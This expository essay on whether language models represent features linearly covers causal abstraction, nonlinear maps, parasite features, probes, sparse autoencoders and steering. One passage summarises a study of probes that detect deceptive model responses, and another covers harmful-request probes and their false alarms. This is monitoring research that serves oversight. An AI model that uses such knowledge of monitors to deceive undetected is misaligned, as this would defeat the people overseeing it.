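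The assumption also had a good record in language models until at least mid-2025. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. It counted circular representations of weekdays as linear but multidimensional. However, researchers had mostly searched with linear tools, which weakens this evidence.

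### Why explanations need some restriction

There is also a more theoretical argument for assuming linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if researchers may use arbitrary nonlinear maps between a network and an algorithm, then under fairly mild conditions any network can be said to implement any algorithm for the task it solves.

The theorem keeps the swap from distributed alignment search but replaces the rotation with a map φ, which may be any function that can be reversed:

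$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big[(I-\Pi)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) + \Pi\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big].$$

As before, Π picks out the coordinates to swap. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that different inputs always produce different activations. At every layer, each possible output must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

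An invented example shows how such a map can mislead. It involves a network that adds whole numbers correctly and an absurd algorithm for the same task. The algorithm first records whether the first number is prime. It then checks the record against the number, gives the correct sum if they agree, and adds 1 to the sum if they don't. In normal use the record is always right, so the algorithm adds correctly. But if the base is 7 + 5 and the source is 9 + 5, replacing the base's record with the source's, "not prime", should change the answer from 12 to 13.

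It is implausible that the network does this, but φ can still map the activation for 7 + 5 to a point whose first coordinate stands for "prime" and whose other coordinates identify the problem. It can do the same for 9 + 5, with "not prime" in the first coordinate. Replacing the first coordinate for 7 + 5 with the one for 9 + 5 then gives a point that stands for "not prime" and 7 + 5. No input produces that point, so φ can map it back to any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer 13. Repeating this for every pair of problems gives a perfect score, even though all the computation involving primes happens inside φ.

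*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose one. The Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million didn't. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and they scored 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

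In another task, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether comparing the first two for equality gave the same answer as comparing the last two. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network represented the two intermediate answers. Nonlinear maps showed no such difference between layers, and they also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

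### Which restriction to choose

The theorem shows that a good match is informative only if researchers restrict the maps. It doesn't show that networks represent features linearly, because many other restrictions would also stop φ from acting as a lookup table. The strictest option in these experiments allowed swaps only between individual neurons, and it generally did worst. If the strictest restriction were the correct one, we would have to prefer neurons to directions.

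Researchers could also allow nonlinear maps but require them to work on new cases. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used one set of names for training and a different set for testing, the nonlinear map scored poorly. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from some examples and apply it to others. Researchers could instead test a specific nonlinear formula, like the decaying scales that described the small recurrent networks. Such a formula has few adjustable numbers, so it can easily fail to fit the data.

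Sutter and his colleagues were inclined to favor linear maps because their scores, unlike those of nonlinear maps, tracked the network's progress in training. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps had also learned part of the task. Sutter and his colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

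A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious problem with linear maps. It considers the rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, which no competent language model follows. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first represents the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman"), and the second represents the verb's number, which is plural when the coordinate is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The network's choice of verb depends only on the second coordinate.

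Now apply the one-direction intervention from the test for plural subjects, with *w* = (1, 0) to read the gender and *a* = (1, 1) to move the activation. Swapping "woman" into the sentence about the man gives

$$(-1,-1) + 2\times(1,1) = (1,1),$$

and the verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts. The intervention has read one feature and used the result to change an unrelated one. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature, and they prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output.

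Using a rotation reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. It means measuring and changing the activation along the same direction, so in this example the verb coordinate can shift by at most half the gap between the genders, which is 1, just enough to reach the boundary. If the genders were farther apart, a rotation could move the activation across the boundary too. A better precaution here is to move the activation only along the difference between the average activations for the two genders, (1, 0), which leaves the verb coordinate unchanged.

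The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues made the subject's gender control the verb by adding a small linear step to the usual rotation. They then used the same kind of map to look for a variable that records whether to carry a one in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Copying this variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the new map found something that behaved like it.

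Researchers would expect to find the carry, unlike the rule about gender and verbs, so they could easily have accepted this result. But in the plane that the map selected, the direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Deleting the whole plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the model adds without relying on that plane.

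Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the linear maps they use to relate brain recordings to computer models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, some consider such maps too permissive and others unnecessarily restrictive. Both complaints can be right for language models, because linear maps can recover variables that the network doesn't use and fail to recover others that it does.

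### How well linear tools work in practice

Someone who treats linearity only as a method still claims that linear tools are good enough for a particular job. That claim fails if a practical alternative does clearly better, or if the tools stop working on new data. This resembles Lakatos's standard, with useful tools in place of successful predictions. Researchers can make this comparison for reading a feature with a linear function, splitting activations into a sparse sum of directions, or steering along one direction, and one method can fail without affecting the others.

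*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes that try to distinguish honest from deceptive responses. It scores each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a model with a billion parameters, the linear probe scored 0.999 and a small neural network scored 1.000. The linear probe was therefore enough for this task. But the task was so easy that a nonlinear probe had almost no room to do better, so the comparison was a weak test of linear readout.

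Linear probes can also keep working after the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful requests, trained on a base model, to two later versions of that model in each of four model families. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, yet the probes ranked requests about as well as before. This makes sense because the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a probe along the old direction still picks up most of a change along the new one.

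The same probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which would be a serious problem in deployment. It isn't clear that linearity caused these errors. The probes may have learned from data in which harmful-sounding words and harmful intentions nearly always went together, and a nonlinear probe trained on the same data could easily make the same mistake.

Differences between probes sometimes have nothing to do with linearity. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on the kind of data used to train them, and 0.20 to 0.28 lower on another dataset. On that second dataset, the three probes that used every word of the conversation scored 0.737 to 0.774, while the two that used only the last word scored about 0.687. This gap came from which activations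 the probes received, so it isn't evidence for or against linear readout or sparse decomposition.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained some probes on the output of sparse autoencoders and others directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The direct methods included logistic regression, which is linear, and several nonlinear ones. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether adding the sparse autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on test data.

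With plenty of balanced data, the sparse autoencoders were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help on average when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. They did no better than logistic regression when the training data had wrong labels, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations.

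An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders when they combined information from every word. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found a similar advantage, with autoencoders beating a last-word baseline on 19.6% of tasks. Once they also let the ordinary probes learn which words to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. One exception was a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single dictionary entry judged the mislabeled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did.

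These results count against the usefulness of current sparse autoencoders for this job, but not against linear readout, because logistic regression was one of the methods the autoencoders failed to beat. They are also only weak evidence against the idea that activations are sparse sums of directions, because if a feature has a direction, a linear probe can find it without a dictionary, given enough examples. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer little advantage.

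The working assumption looks weakest in steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tried seven kinds of training prompt for each behavior. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Better prompts therefore seem unlikely to make steering reliable. This fits the thesis's conclusion that a single direction is too simple for some behaviors, but a direct comparison with a nonlinear steering method would be stronger evidence.

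### What linear tools can miss

Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is best seen as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a universal law. This view fits the evidence, but nobody can yet calculate where the approximation will fail for a new feature in a new model. Surveyors use plane geometry as an approximation too, and they can calculate the distance at which it becomes too inaccurate. Researchers studying models have to look for the failures, and linear tools are poorly suited to finding them.

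A linear probe can fail even when the network stores the information. This happened with the small recurrent networks, whose states held the whole sequence. Sparse autoencoders can also hide structure by splitting a curve into many dictionary entries.

A successful probe can be just as misleading. Suppose that a model represents how positive a review is by its position on an arc, from −60 degrees for the worst reviews to 60 degrees for the best, with the activation for angle θ at

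$$(\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta).$$

A linear probe can read the first coordinate. If the reviews are spread evenly along the arc, that reading has a correlation of 0.999 with the angle, so a nonlinear probe could improve on it only slightly, and the linear probe's score would not suggest a curve.

The curve matters for steering because a straight path leaves it, as with the circle of weekdays. Halfway from the worst review to the best, the path passes through (0, 0.5), but the activation for a neutral review is (0, 1). The probe outputs zero for both points, so it can't show that the model never produces (0, 0.5).
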